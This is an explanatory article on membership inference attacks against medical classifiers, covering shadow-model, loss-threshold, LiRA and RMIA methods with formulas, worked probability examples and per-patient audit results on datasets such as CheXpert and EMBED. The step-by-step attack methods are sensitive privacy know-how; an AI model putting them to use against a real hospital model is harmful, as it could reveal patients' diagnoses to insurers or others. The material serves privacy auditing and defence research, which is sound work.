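# Membership inference attacks on medical classifiers and whether DP-SGD defends against them

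## Why is it sensitive that a patient's record trained a model?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes a medical record, such as a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a set of blood values, and returns a probability for one or more conditions. Its developers build it from a training set of past patients' records, each labeled with the right answer. One public collection, CheXpert, holds 224,313 chest radiographs from 64,539 patients of Stanford Hospital, labeled for 14 conditions. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the outputs fit the labels. A hospital can then put the model behind a prediction interface, where a clinician uploads a new radiograph and gets back a probability, which is the model's confidence. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 78% chance of pneumonia.

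A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record (the target record) was in the training data of a particular model (the target model). Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. The training set stays with the developer, but the model tends to be slightly more confident on members than on comparable non-members, and an outsider can exploit this difference. The attacker gets a yes-or-no answer, usually an uncertain one, and does not recover the record itself.

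DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how far each example can move the model's parameters at each training step, and it adds random noise to every step. The noise can reduce diagnostic accuracy, so it matters how much harm a successful attack would do, which depends mostly on who is in the training set.

### When membership amounts to a diagnosis

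The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a model that predicts when a patient will leave hospital in its guidance *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* An attacker who finds that a person's record trained the model learns that this person visited one of the participating hospitals while the data was being collected. This reveals little, because most people have been to a hospital. The same discovery would be serious if every patient in the training set had dementia or HIV. Knolle and colleagues similarly argue that revealing someone's membership in a general population may be harmless, but that membership in a narrow disease-specific or centre-specific cohort acts as a proxy for medical information. Moritz Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that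 "the more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk."

A model that predicts the course of a disease or the response to a treatment is usually trained only on patients with that disease, so membership in its training set reveals the diagnosis. A pneumonia detector sounds more sensitive, but it needs radiographs with and without pneumonia to learn to tell them apart, so membership does not reveal whether the patient had pneumonia.

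Knolle and colleagues' example is of this second kind. SCORPIO is a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will benefit from immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Reynolds reports in *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?*, an article from the US National Cancer Institute, that its developers first built it using data from about 2,000 patients who had received these drugs at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The key inputs Reynolds names are age, sex, body mass index and measurements from standard blood panels, none of which is specific to cancer. But everyone in the training set had cancer, so an attack that correctly identifies someone as a member of that set reveals that they had cancer.

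A cohort can also be sensitive because of where its records come from. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) uses the term "participation privacy" for this concern: even if no waveform or clinical label leaks, membership may reveal that someone belongs to an institution or took part in a study. Being a patient of a large general hospital reveals little about a person, but a record from an addiction-treatment programme is close to a diagnosis.

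The idea of testing for membership comes from genomics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) presents a test for whether a given person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. The test uses hundreds of thousands of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At SNP number $j$, a person's own frequency of one variant, $Y_j$, is 0, 0.5 or 1. The test compares $Y_j$ with the variant's frequency in the mixture, $M_j$, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, $Pop_j$, by computing $|Y_j - Pop_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$. The result is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. A single SNP provides almost no evidence, but the small differences add up across the genome. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people,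 Homer and colleagues identified every contributor with no false positives, including people who had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. They concluded that publishing only group frequencies does not hide who took part in a genetic study. Such studies commonly compare people who have a disease with a control group, so learning that someone was in the disease group reveals that they have the disease. An attacker tries to learn the same thing from a trained medical classifier, namely whether a given person's data was included, although a classifier is a far more complicated summary of its data than a table of frequencies.

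### What the attacker needs

Georg Kaissis, a senior author on the audit by Knolle and colleagues, says in the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that an attacker needs access to the target model, the target record, and computers running models for the same type of data.

An attacker may need little access to the model. Most of the research assumes black-box access, in which the attacker can submit inputs and see predictions but cannot inspect the parameters. The attack that Knolle and colleagues study needs only one query to the target model for each target record, so anyone who can pass as an ordinary user can carry it out. Some clinical models are open to everyone, such as LORIS, a relative of SCORPIO that runs on a US government website. SCORPIO's developers are also building a public platform. Knolle and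 colleagues leave aside attackers who have the parameters, reasoning that a careful operator would not release them. But withholding a simple model's parameters may not keep them secret. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) recovered the parameters of LORIS through its public interface. They then identified with high confidence which groups of patients it had been trained on, which is easier than identifying one person.

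The target record is harder to obtain. Kaissis suggests that an attacker could get it through a cyberattack, for example. The record need not be complete. In Knolle and colleagues' experiments, some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, complaints and vital signs, or one of the twelve leads of an ECG. The standard attacks also use the model's confidence in the correct label, so the attacker has to know or guess that label.

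The attacker uses the computers to compare the model's output for a record with that of a reference model, a similar model that wasn't trained on that record. Without this comparison, the attacker can't tell whether a confidence of 78% suggests that the model trained on the record. The attacker can train a reference model or, in some cases, download one.

### Does the attacker not know the diagnosis already?

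Learning that a patient's record trained a model can reveal a sensitive fact that the record itself may not contain. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical studies with case and control groups, where the sensitive fact is which group a record belongs to. The paper uses this example to answer an objection to the second requirement, that anyone who holds a patient's record can already read it and so gains nothing from learning its membership.

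Doctors order blood panels and ECGs for many reasons, and the results often show no trace of the disease that later brings the patient into a research cohort. Someone who steals a laboratory's files may find names next to albumin and white cell values, but not the reason for the test. Suppose one of those panels was used to train an immunotherapy model. According to the Technical University of Munich statement, the blood test alone does not show whether the person is ill, but evidence of membership makes it more likely that the person has or had cancer. Similarly, if a hospital later trained a model on the ECGs of its dementia patients, evidence that the training set included an ECG from a routine check before surgery would make it more likely that the patient has dementia.

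For some models, membership reveals little because the record already shows the diagnosis. A radiograph with a visible tumour is one example. LORIS takes the type of cancer as one of its six inputs, so anyone with a complete LORIS record already knows the diagnosis and can learn only which hospital or study the patient came from. The standard attack also requires the record's label. If a model detects the disease that makes its training set sensitive, the attacker must therefore supply the diagnosis. SCORPIO's label is what happened after treatment, and an attacker who does not know it could try each possible outcome, presumably with some loss of reliability. The attack is therefore most harmful when everyone in the training set has the same condition, their records do not reveal it, and the model predicts something else.

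Knolle illustrates the harm with an invented case. A former cancer patient, healthy for years, applies for private supplementary insurance. The insurer has learned, through a data broker or a risk profile, that the applicant's record was used to train a tumour-analysis model, and sets the premium accordingly. The applicant may never find out why. No one has reported such a case, and it would require an attacker, a buyer and a leaked record.

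Gaucher and colleagues give a second reason, which does not depend on the cohort. Membership inference is the simplest meaningful attack on privacy, so a model vulnerable to it may have worse problems, such as letting an attacker reconstruct training records. Developers therefore also run the attack on their own models as a privacy audit, which is informative even for a pneumonia detector whose membership list would not embarrass anyone.

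### How to measure an attack

An attack normally produces a score for each record, and the attacker answers "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. To test the attack, a researcher runs it on records whose membership status is known. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it calls members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

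*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses a game to define advantage, a common measure of an attacker's success. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to say which it is. Advantage is twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one, which equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An attacker who guesses at random scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1.

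The other figure is the attack AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a member gets a higher attack score than a non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Medical researchers use the same statistic to grade the classifier's diagnoses. This diagnostic AUC is the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A hospital wants a diagnostic AUC close to 1 and an attack AUC close to 0.5.

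Neither summary tells an attacker how far to trust a positive answer about one person. For that, the attacker needs the two rates separately and also a prior, the probability of membership before the attack. Bayes' theorem combines them:

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{p \times TPR}{p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR}$$

Here $p$ is the prior probability of membership, and $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an attack has a $TPR$ of 10% and an $FPR$ of 0.1%, and the training set includes the records of 1,000 people in a city of 200,000. The prior for a random resident is 0.5%. If the attacker could test everyone, the attack would flag 100 of the 1,000 members and 199 of the 199,000 non-members, so a flagged resident would be a member with probability 100/299, or about 33%. If the attacker also knows that the target was a patient at the cancer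 centre that supplied the records, during the years they cover, and that half of those patients' records are in the training set, the prior is 50%. A positive result then raises the probability of membership to about 99%.

This attack has an advantage of only 0.099. Another attack could reach exactly the same advantage with a true-positive rate of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45.1%, and its positive answers would be nearly worthless:

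| Prior probability of membership | After a positive, rates 10% and 0.1% | After a positive, rates 55% and 45.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 92% | 12% |
| 50% | 99% | 55% |

The first attack flags few people, but most of those it flags are members, provided the prior probability of membership is not too small. It misses 90% of members, so it is no use for ruling anyone out. A negative result lowers a prior of 0.5% only to about 0.45%.

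Researchers disagree about how high the probability of membership must be before privacy is lost. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set the threshold at 95%, assuming a prior of 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. Below that threshold, they argue, the patient can plausibly deny having been in the data. The first attack in the table, at 92%, would fall just short. Their more basic argument is that the attacker cannot be sure the matching record belongs to the target, rather than to someone else with the same known attributes, unless the training set covers a whole population. If it does, everyone is a member and there is nothing to infer.

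That second argument is persuasive if the attacker knows only a target's age, sex and postcode. It is much less so if the attacker has a full blood panel or an ECG trace, which two people will hardly ever share. And when everyone in a cohort has the same disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis, as Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the attack's own error rate.

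The 95% bar is a reasonable standard for proof, but an insurer does not need proof to raise a premium. The insurer would care about the probability of the disease, which can exceed the probability of membership because non-members fall ill too. Suppose that 5% of the non-members in the city have or had cancer, and that the attack's errors are unrelated to who is ill. Before the attack, a random resident's chance of a cancer history is about 5.5%. After a positive answer, it is about 37%, even though the resident probably was not in the training set.

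## How does a membership inference attack work?

The attacker has to decide whether the target model's confidence in the correct label is higher than it would have been if the target record had not been in the training data. This is hard because some records are easier to classify than others. A model may be 95% confident about a textbook case of pneumonia it has never seen, but the same confidence about a faint, ambiguous case suggests that the case was in the training data. Early attacks mostly did not account for this difference, and later ones are largely attempts to do so.

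### The shadow-model attack

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried membership testing over from genomics to machine learning. The attacker trains several reference models, which Shokri and colleagues called shadow models, and so knows exactly which records went into each of them. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target model's training data and draws several random training sets from them.
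2. On each of these sets the attacker trains a reference model, ideally of the same type as the target model.
3. The attacker queries each reference model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and marks each output "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs. Each class of the target model gets its own attack model.
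5. The attacker submits the target record to the target model and passes the output to the attack model, which returns a probability of membership.

The records in step 1 need not be real. Shokri and colleagues also made synthetic ones by starting from a random record, changing a few features at a time, and keeping the changes that raised the target model's confidence. For a model of shopping habits with 600 yes-or-no features, each synthetic record took 156 queries on average. When the attack was built with synthetic records instead of real ones, the share of its "member" labels that were correct fell from 94% to about 90%, and the share of members it found fell from 99% to 53%. The method would probably fail for high-resolution images, where the space of possible inputs is too large to search.

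Shokri and colleagues ran their medical test on hospital discharge records for 2006 to 2009, released by the Texas Department of State Health Services. The dataset had 67,330 records, each with 6,170 yes-or-no features covering diagnoses, causes of injury and general facts such as age and length of stay. The target model predicted which of the 100 most frequent procedures was the patient's main one. They trained it on 10,000 records, used ten reference models, and tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members.

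The researchers attacked two kinds of target model. Against a model built by Google's automated prediction service, 65.7% of the records that the attack labeled as members were members, compared with 50% for guessing. Against a neural network that the researchers trained themselves, the figure was 77%, and the attack found 95% of all members. It classified 83% of all records correctly.

The second result implies a false-positive rate of about 28%. If the prior probability of membership is 10%, a positive answer raises it only to about 27%. For a random resident with a prior of 0.5%, it stays below 2%. The target models were also poor, and the neural network chose the right procedure for only 55% of new patients. The experiment showed that a model trained on hospital records can leak membership, but this attack could not have singled out one patient with any confidence.

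### The loss threshold

Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack that needs no reference models. It uses the loss, the penalty that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is normally $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 95% gives a loss of 0.05 and a confidence of 50% gives 0.69. The attacker picks one threshold and calls every record with a lower loss a member. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the shadow-model attack, with far less computation and background knowledge.

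A single loss threshold works poorly when the attacker needs to be sure that a record is a member. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where it should have been most certain of membership, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members.

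A model will be very confident about a clear picture of a truck whether or not it trained on that picture, so the lowest losses belong to records that are easy to classify and not especially to members. A high loss is more informative, because a model seldom does badly on a record it trained on. The loss threshold is therefore good at recognizing non-members, which is of little use to an insurer looking for former cancer patients. On the Texas data, Carlini and colleagues found that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold caught 0.1% of members, the same as guessing would.

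### LiRA

The remedy is to calibrate the threshold to each record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, a 2024 paper on testing defences, notes that this greatly improves the attack. Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) does this by comparing two explanations of the target model's confidence.

The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, including the target record in half of the samples. The attacker then measures each model's confidence in the record's correct label. This gives one group of values to expect if the record was in the training data and another to expect if it was not.

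Raw confidences are awkward to compare, because they crowd together near 0 and 1. LiRA spreads them out with the logit transform:

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The transformation turns a confidence of 50% into 0, 73% into 1, 95% into about 3, and 99.9% into 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the transformed values roughly follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), whereas neither the confidence nor the loss does. A mean and a standard deviation define a bell curve, so the attacker can describe both groups with four numbers: $\mu_{in}$ and $\sigma_{in}$ for models trained on the record, and $\mu_{out}$ and $\sigma_{out}$ for the others.

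The attacker then queries the target model, transforms its confidence to a logit $\phi_{obs}$, and divides the height of one curve at that point by the height of the other:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs};\ \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs};\ \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same number can find more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two curves are accurate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that the test may be less than optimal when the real distributions are not Gaussian.

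Suppose that the logits for one patient's ECG have a mean of 3 among models trained on it and a mean of 1 among the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model returns a confidence of 96%, which is a logit of 3.2. This is 0.2 standard deviations above the member mean and 2.2 above the non-member mean, so the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.2^2/2}}{e^{-2.2^2/2}} = e^{2.4} \approx 11$$

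The observed confidence is about 11 times more likely if the ECG was in the training data than if it wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the attacker multiplies the prior odds of membership by 11. A prior probability of 50% rises to about 92%, but one of 0.5% rises only to about 5%.

The same four numbers also show how exposed this ECG is in general, before anyone looks at a particular target model. Its attack AUC is the probability that a model trained on the ECG gives a higher logit than a model that was not. The difference between two independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, which gives a closed formula:

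$$\text{attack AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2+\sigma_{out}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For the ECG in the example, the result is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.92. If the means differed by only 0.1, it would be about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With both standard deviations still at 1, the formula and the curves give:

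| Gap between the mean logits | Attack AUC | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 82% |

At this strict false-positive rate, the attacker would miss the ECG in 86% of the models trained on it, even though the attack has a high AUC of 0.92.

Knolle and colleagues used this formula to score every record separately, with 200 models per dataset. These scores measure something different from the attack AUC that most papers report, which pools all records and tests them against one model. If most records have a gap near zero and a few have a gap of 4, the pooled AUC will be close to 0.5.

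LiRA finds more members than a single loss threshold does. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold found none of the members. Setting a separate threshold for each photograph raised the share found to 1.7%, and adding the logit transform and Gaussian curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each photograph, which it might have seen in training, raised it to 8.4%. On the Texas data, LiRA found 33.2% of members at the same false-positive rate. At those rates, a positive result would raise the probability that a record is a member from 0.5% to about 63%. Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the Texas result, because they consider the data too simple to be a meaningful benchmark.

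The attack worked just as well when the reference models' training data did not overlap with the target model's, and only slightly worse when the attacker guessed the wrong model design. It was less effective when the attacker's data came from a different source, as it would if the attacker used another hospital's records. Adding gradient information, which requires access to the model's internals, raised the attack AUC but did not help identify more members at the low false-positive rates that matter most.

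LiRA's main drawback is the number of reference models it needs. Carlini and colleagues used 256 in most experiments and found that the benefit of adding more tapered off above 64. Training that many is feasible for small models (a CIFAR-10 model took them six minutes, so 256 would take about a day), but half of the models must train on the target record, so an attacker who obtains a new patient's record has to train new ones. An offline variant avoids this by using only models that did not train on the record and measuring how unusually high the target model's confidence is compared with theirs. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this variant found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art for attackers with enough reference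 models.

### RMIA

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) presents the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which can work with one or two reference models because it also compares the target record with other records from the same population.

For the target record $x$, the attacker divides the target model's confidence by the average confidence of the reference models. A ratio above 1 means that the target model is more confident than expected. The attacker does the same for many other records $z$, and the score is the share of them that $x$ beats by at least a factor $\gamma$:

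$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_z\left(\frac{p_{target}(x)\,/\,\bar p(x)}{p_{target}(z)\,/\,\bar p(z)} \ge \gamma\right)$$

Here $p_{target}$ is the target model's confidence in the correct label and $\bar p$ is the expected confidence. The comparison with other records is useful because the target model may be better trained than the reference model. It would then be more confident about nearly everyone, and a high ratio for one patient would not be evidence of membership.

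The expected confidence should average over models that did and did not train on $x$. An attacker with a downloaded reference model has only the second kind, so RMIA adjusts the figure upwards:

$$\bar p(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+a)\,\bar p_{out}(x) + (1-a)\right]$$

The constant $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker can choose it by running a practice attack on the reference model. With $a = 0.3$, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a reference confidence of 70% becomes an expected confidence of 80.5%. If the target model returns 95%, the ratio is 1.18. If this exceeds the ratios of 980 out of 1,000 comparison records, the score with $\gamma = 1$ is 0.98. An attacker who labels every record scoring at least 0.98 a member should expect a false-positive rate of about 2%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2 in their experiments, which worked slightly better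 at very low false-positive rates.

They compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of reference models:

| Reference models | Attack AUC of LiRA | Attack AUC of RMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1, not trained on the target record | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 2, not trained on it | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 4, not trained on it | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 127, not trained on it | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 254, half of them trained on it | 0.72 | 0.72 |

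With hundreds of models of both kinds, the attacks perform about equally well by this measure. The large differences are in the upper rows, though these may understate LiRA's performance. Zarifzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they got much weaker results from LiRA's offline variant than Carlini and colleagues had reported, even with the original code. RMIA also improves with more reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it found 1.2% of members with one reference model and 4.2% with 127.

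RMIA could also still separate members from non-members when the non-members came from a different image collection, while offline LiRA did little better than guessing. An insurer would face a similar situation if it tested applicants from all over the country against one hospital's model. Knolle and colleagues ran RMIA in a similarly realistic way, with a single downloaded reference model, and it did better than guessing against two public chest X-ray classifiers.

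One attack may identify a training record that another misses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran LiRA and two other attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same false-positive rate and found that the attacks flagged largely different members. Even three runs of the shadow-model attack that differed only in their random seed classified many records differently. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, combining several attacks and runs found five times as many members as the best single attack. A hospital that tests its model with a single run of one attack may therefore underestimate the risk.

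### Models that diagnose several conditions at once

LiRA and RMIA assume that each record has one correct label and that the model's probabilities add up to 100%. Neither is true of a typical chest X-ray classifier. A patient can have both pneumonia and a fracture, so the model gives each condition a separate probability.

Knolle and colleagues get around this by going back to the raw outputs, the numbers that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. They apply the softmax function, which converts raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into shares that add up to 1, and then sum the shares of the conditions that the patient has:

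$$c = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{present}} e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The attack then treats $c$ as the confidence. An outsider normally sees only the separate probabilities, but can recover the raw outputs by applying the logit transform. If a model gives probabilities of 88%, 73% and 12% for three conditions, the raw outputs are about 2, 1 and −2. For a patient who has the first two conditions, $c$ is 0.987, and its logit is 4.3. Knolle and colleagues also tried fitting a joint Gaussian distribution to all the conditions present. This is a more natural extension of LiRA, but it worked less well, probably because estimating the joint distribution takes more reference models.

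### Why members stand out

The most obvious reason these attacks work is overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training records than on new ones. An attacker can exploit this without using the model's confidence, by calling a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data. Google's model of the Texas records correctly classified about 67% of its training records and 52% of new ones, so this crude rule would have had an advantage (the difference between the two rates) of 0.15.

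Overfitting is therefore sufficient for an attack, as Yeom and colleagues proved. They also proved that it is not necessary, but they used a rather artificial example in which a malicious developer alters the training algorithm so that the model's answers secretly encode membership information while its performance on new data stays almost normal. We can infer little from this example about a model that a hospital trains honestly.

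The evidence from ordinary training is more relevant. Shokri and colleagues found that a Google model leaked more than an Amazon model that was more overfitted. Carlini and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 models and found some pairs with the same gap between training and test accuracy in which one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. More accurate models also tended to be more vulnerable. These results don't prove that a model with no gap would leak, but they make the gap a poor measure of safety. Because the gap is an average, it can be small even when a few patients are highly exposed. If one patient in a thousand has a gap of 4 between the two mean logits and everyone else has none, the average gap is 0.004, yet that one patient is almost completely exposed.

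*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) argues that leakage has several causes and that different attacks detect different ones. An attack that uses one threshold for all records depends mainly on overfitting. Attacks that calibrate to each record can also detect memorization, where the model has learned something about one record.

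Vitaly Feldman offers an explanation for why a well-trained model would memorize anything in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Informally, an algorithm memorizes a record's label if the model predicts that label after training on the record, but would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. The distance between LiRA's two curves measures something close to this.

Feldman observes that many datasets have a long tail, a large number of subtypes that are each very rare. Suppose a training set contains a single ECG from a patient with an unusual heart defect. Nothing else in the data resembles it, so an algorithm can learn its label only by memorizing it. The ECG may be a one-off that won't help classify any future patient, or it may be the only example of a subtype that will appear again, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. Together, these rare subtypes can make up a substantial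 share of future cases, so an algorithm that doesn't memorize single examples will get many of those cases wrong. Close-to-optimal accuracy therefore requires memorizing all such examples, including the ones that turn out to be useless.

The useless ones include mislabelled records. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that during training these are statistically indistinguishable from valuable examples of rare groups. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Typical photographs had almost no gap between the two curves, photographs from another collection had a somewhat larger gap, and deliberately mislabelled ones had a much larger gap. A patient whose record carries a wrong diagnosis may therefore be especially exposed, although the attacker would have to know or guess the wrong label.

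Experiments on image and text classification support Feldman's theory, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions hold for more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. The theory seems to suit medical data, since rare diseases and unusual presentations are common in aggregate, and Knolle and colleagues interpret their results as support for it. If the theory holds for medical data, a developer who prevents memorization will lose some accuracy, mostly on patients with rare conditions.

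## How well do the attacks work on unprotected medical models?

The attacks often do little better than guessing when averaged over all patients, but they can be nearly perfect against a few. Knolle and colleagues found this pattern when they audited models for seven clinical datasets. Most earlier studies reported one figure for a whole model. Knolle told Physics World that privacy that only works on average "has little meaning", and Ye and colleagues had objected in 2021 that such averages don't support conclusions about any individual record.

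### An audit of each patient

The seven datasets cover images, heart signals and emergency-department records. The last column gives the diagnostic AUC of the study's standard models, which are small (about 1.5 million parameters).

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest radiographs | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.89 |
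| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest radiographs | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions | 0.85 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | breast density | 0.94 |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the retina | 28,542 | type and stage of eye disease | 0.82 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | unknown | benign, malignant or no growth | 0.87 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs | 18,869 | five groups of heart findings | 0.92 |
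| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | admission to hospital | 0.82 |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so every record was a member for 100 models and a non-member for the other 100. They used LiRA's two bell curves to calculate a separate attack AUC for each record. With this many models, a record that leaks nothing would score 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04, so a score of 0.95 can't be due to chance.

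The first trials split the data by record instead of by patient. This made the attack look weaker against patients with several similar records, presumably because an image left out of the training data often had a near copy in it.

A patient's score is the highest score among their records, on the reasoning that an attacker who gets one record right has exposed the patient. This assumes the attacker holds the most revealing record. Women in EMBED average about 19 mammograms each, and an attacker who stole one at random would usually do worse than the score suggests.

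Noise also inflates the maximum. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, applied the same design to chest X-rays and, as a check, assigned membership at random so there was nothing to detect. One patient in 100 still scored above about 0.61. This inflation is far too small to explain scores near 1.

### Near chance on average

In Knolle and colleagues' audit, every dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, but the attack's pooled results stayed close to guessing because the group was too small to move the average much. If one patient in 1,000 were completely exposed and the rest not at all, an attack that found every exposed member would raise the overall true-positive rate only from 0.1% to 0.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Knolle and colleagues report that even pooled results at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a standard used in recent research,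 don't adequately show the danger. They recommend that audits report results for each person.

Careless training does not explain the result. The researchers used data augmentation (training on slightly altered copies of each image) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. Diagnostic performance came within a few percentage points of published baselines, although each model was trained on data from only half of the patients.

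But average attack performance is sometimes well above chance. Askari and Golnari trained small classifiers on the outputs of large pretrained image models (foundation models), whose parameters they left unchanged. On CheXpert, the attack had a pooled AUC of 0.907 against a classifier with one hidden layer on top of RAD-DINO, a radiology foundation model, and about 60% of patients had a score of at least 0.9. Against a simpler linear classifier on the same outputs, the pooled AUC was 0.694, and 1.4% of patients had a score of at least 0.9. The two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so the attack might work less well with a foundation model that wasn't trained on these images.

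### Larger models expose more patients

Knolle and colleagues also trained larger models on two of the datasets. On Fitzpatrick 17k, they counted the patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.95, treating each photograph as a separate patient because the dataset has no patient identifiers. The first two models are wide residual networks, a standard design for image classification, and the other two are vision transformers, a newer and much larger design.

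| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with attack AUC of at least 0.95 | Approximate number of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 64 × 64 | none | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

Diagnostic performance also improved, especially between the second model and the last, so a hospital choosing on accuracy alone would pick the model that exposes the most patients.

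The hundredfold jump in the last row came from giving the same transformer design larger images, which contain more detail for a model to memorize, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. To save computing time, the researchers also reused the training settings they had tuned for the small model, and tuning each model separately might give different figures.

On CheXpert, exposure also rose with model size, though it was lower overall. The vision transformers were worse at diagnosis there than the wide residual networks, so the extra exposure came with no improvement in diagnosis.

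Training length can affect leakage as much as model size does. When Askari and Golnari trained their one-hidden-layer classifier on the RAD-DINO outputs for 30 passes through the data instead of 5, the pooled attack AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.907, while the diagnostic AUC stayed at 0.770. A version with 8 hidden units instead of 512 leaked little even after 30 passes, but its diagnostic AUC was only 0.665.

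### Who is in the riskiest 1%

In four of the datasets, Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest attack AUC to the whole dataset. In MIMIC-IV-ED, this most vulnerable 1% contained 126% more records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, than expected from their share of the dataset. It also contained 31% more records from Black patients and 18% more from patients with a cancer diagnosis.

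The largest differences were in mammography. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were over-represented by 1,179%, and images of extremely dense breasts by 755%. The models had been trained only on labels for breast density, not tumour findings.

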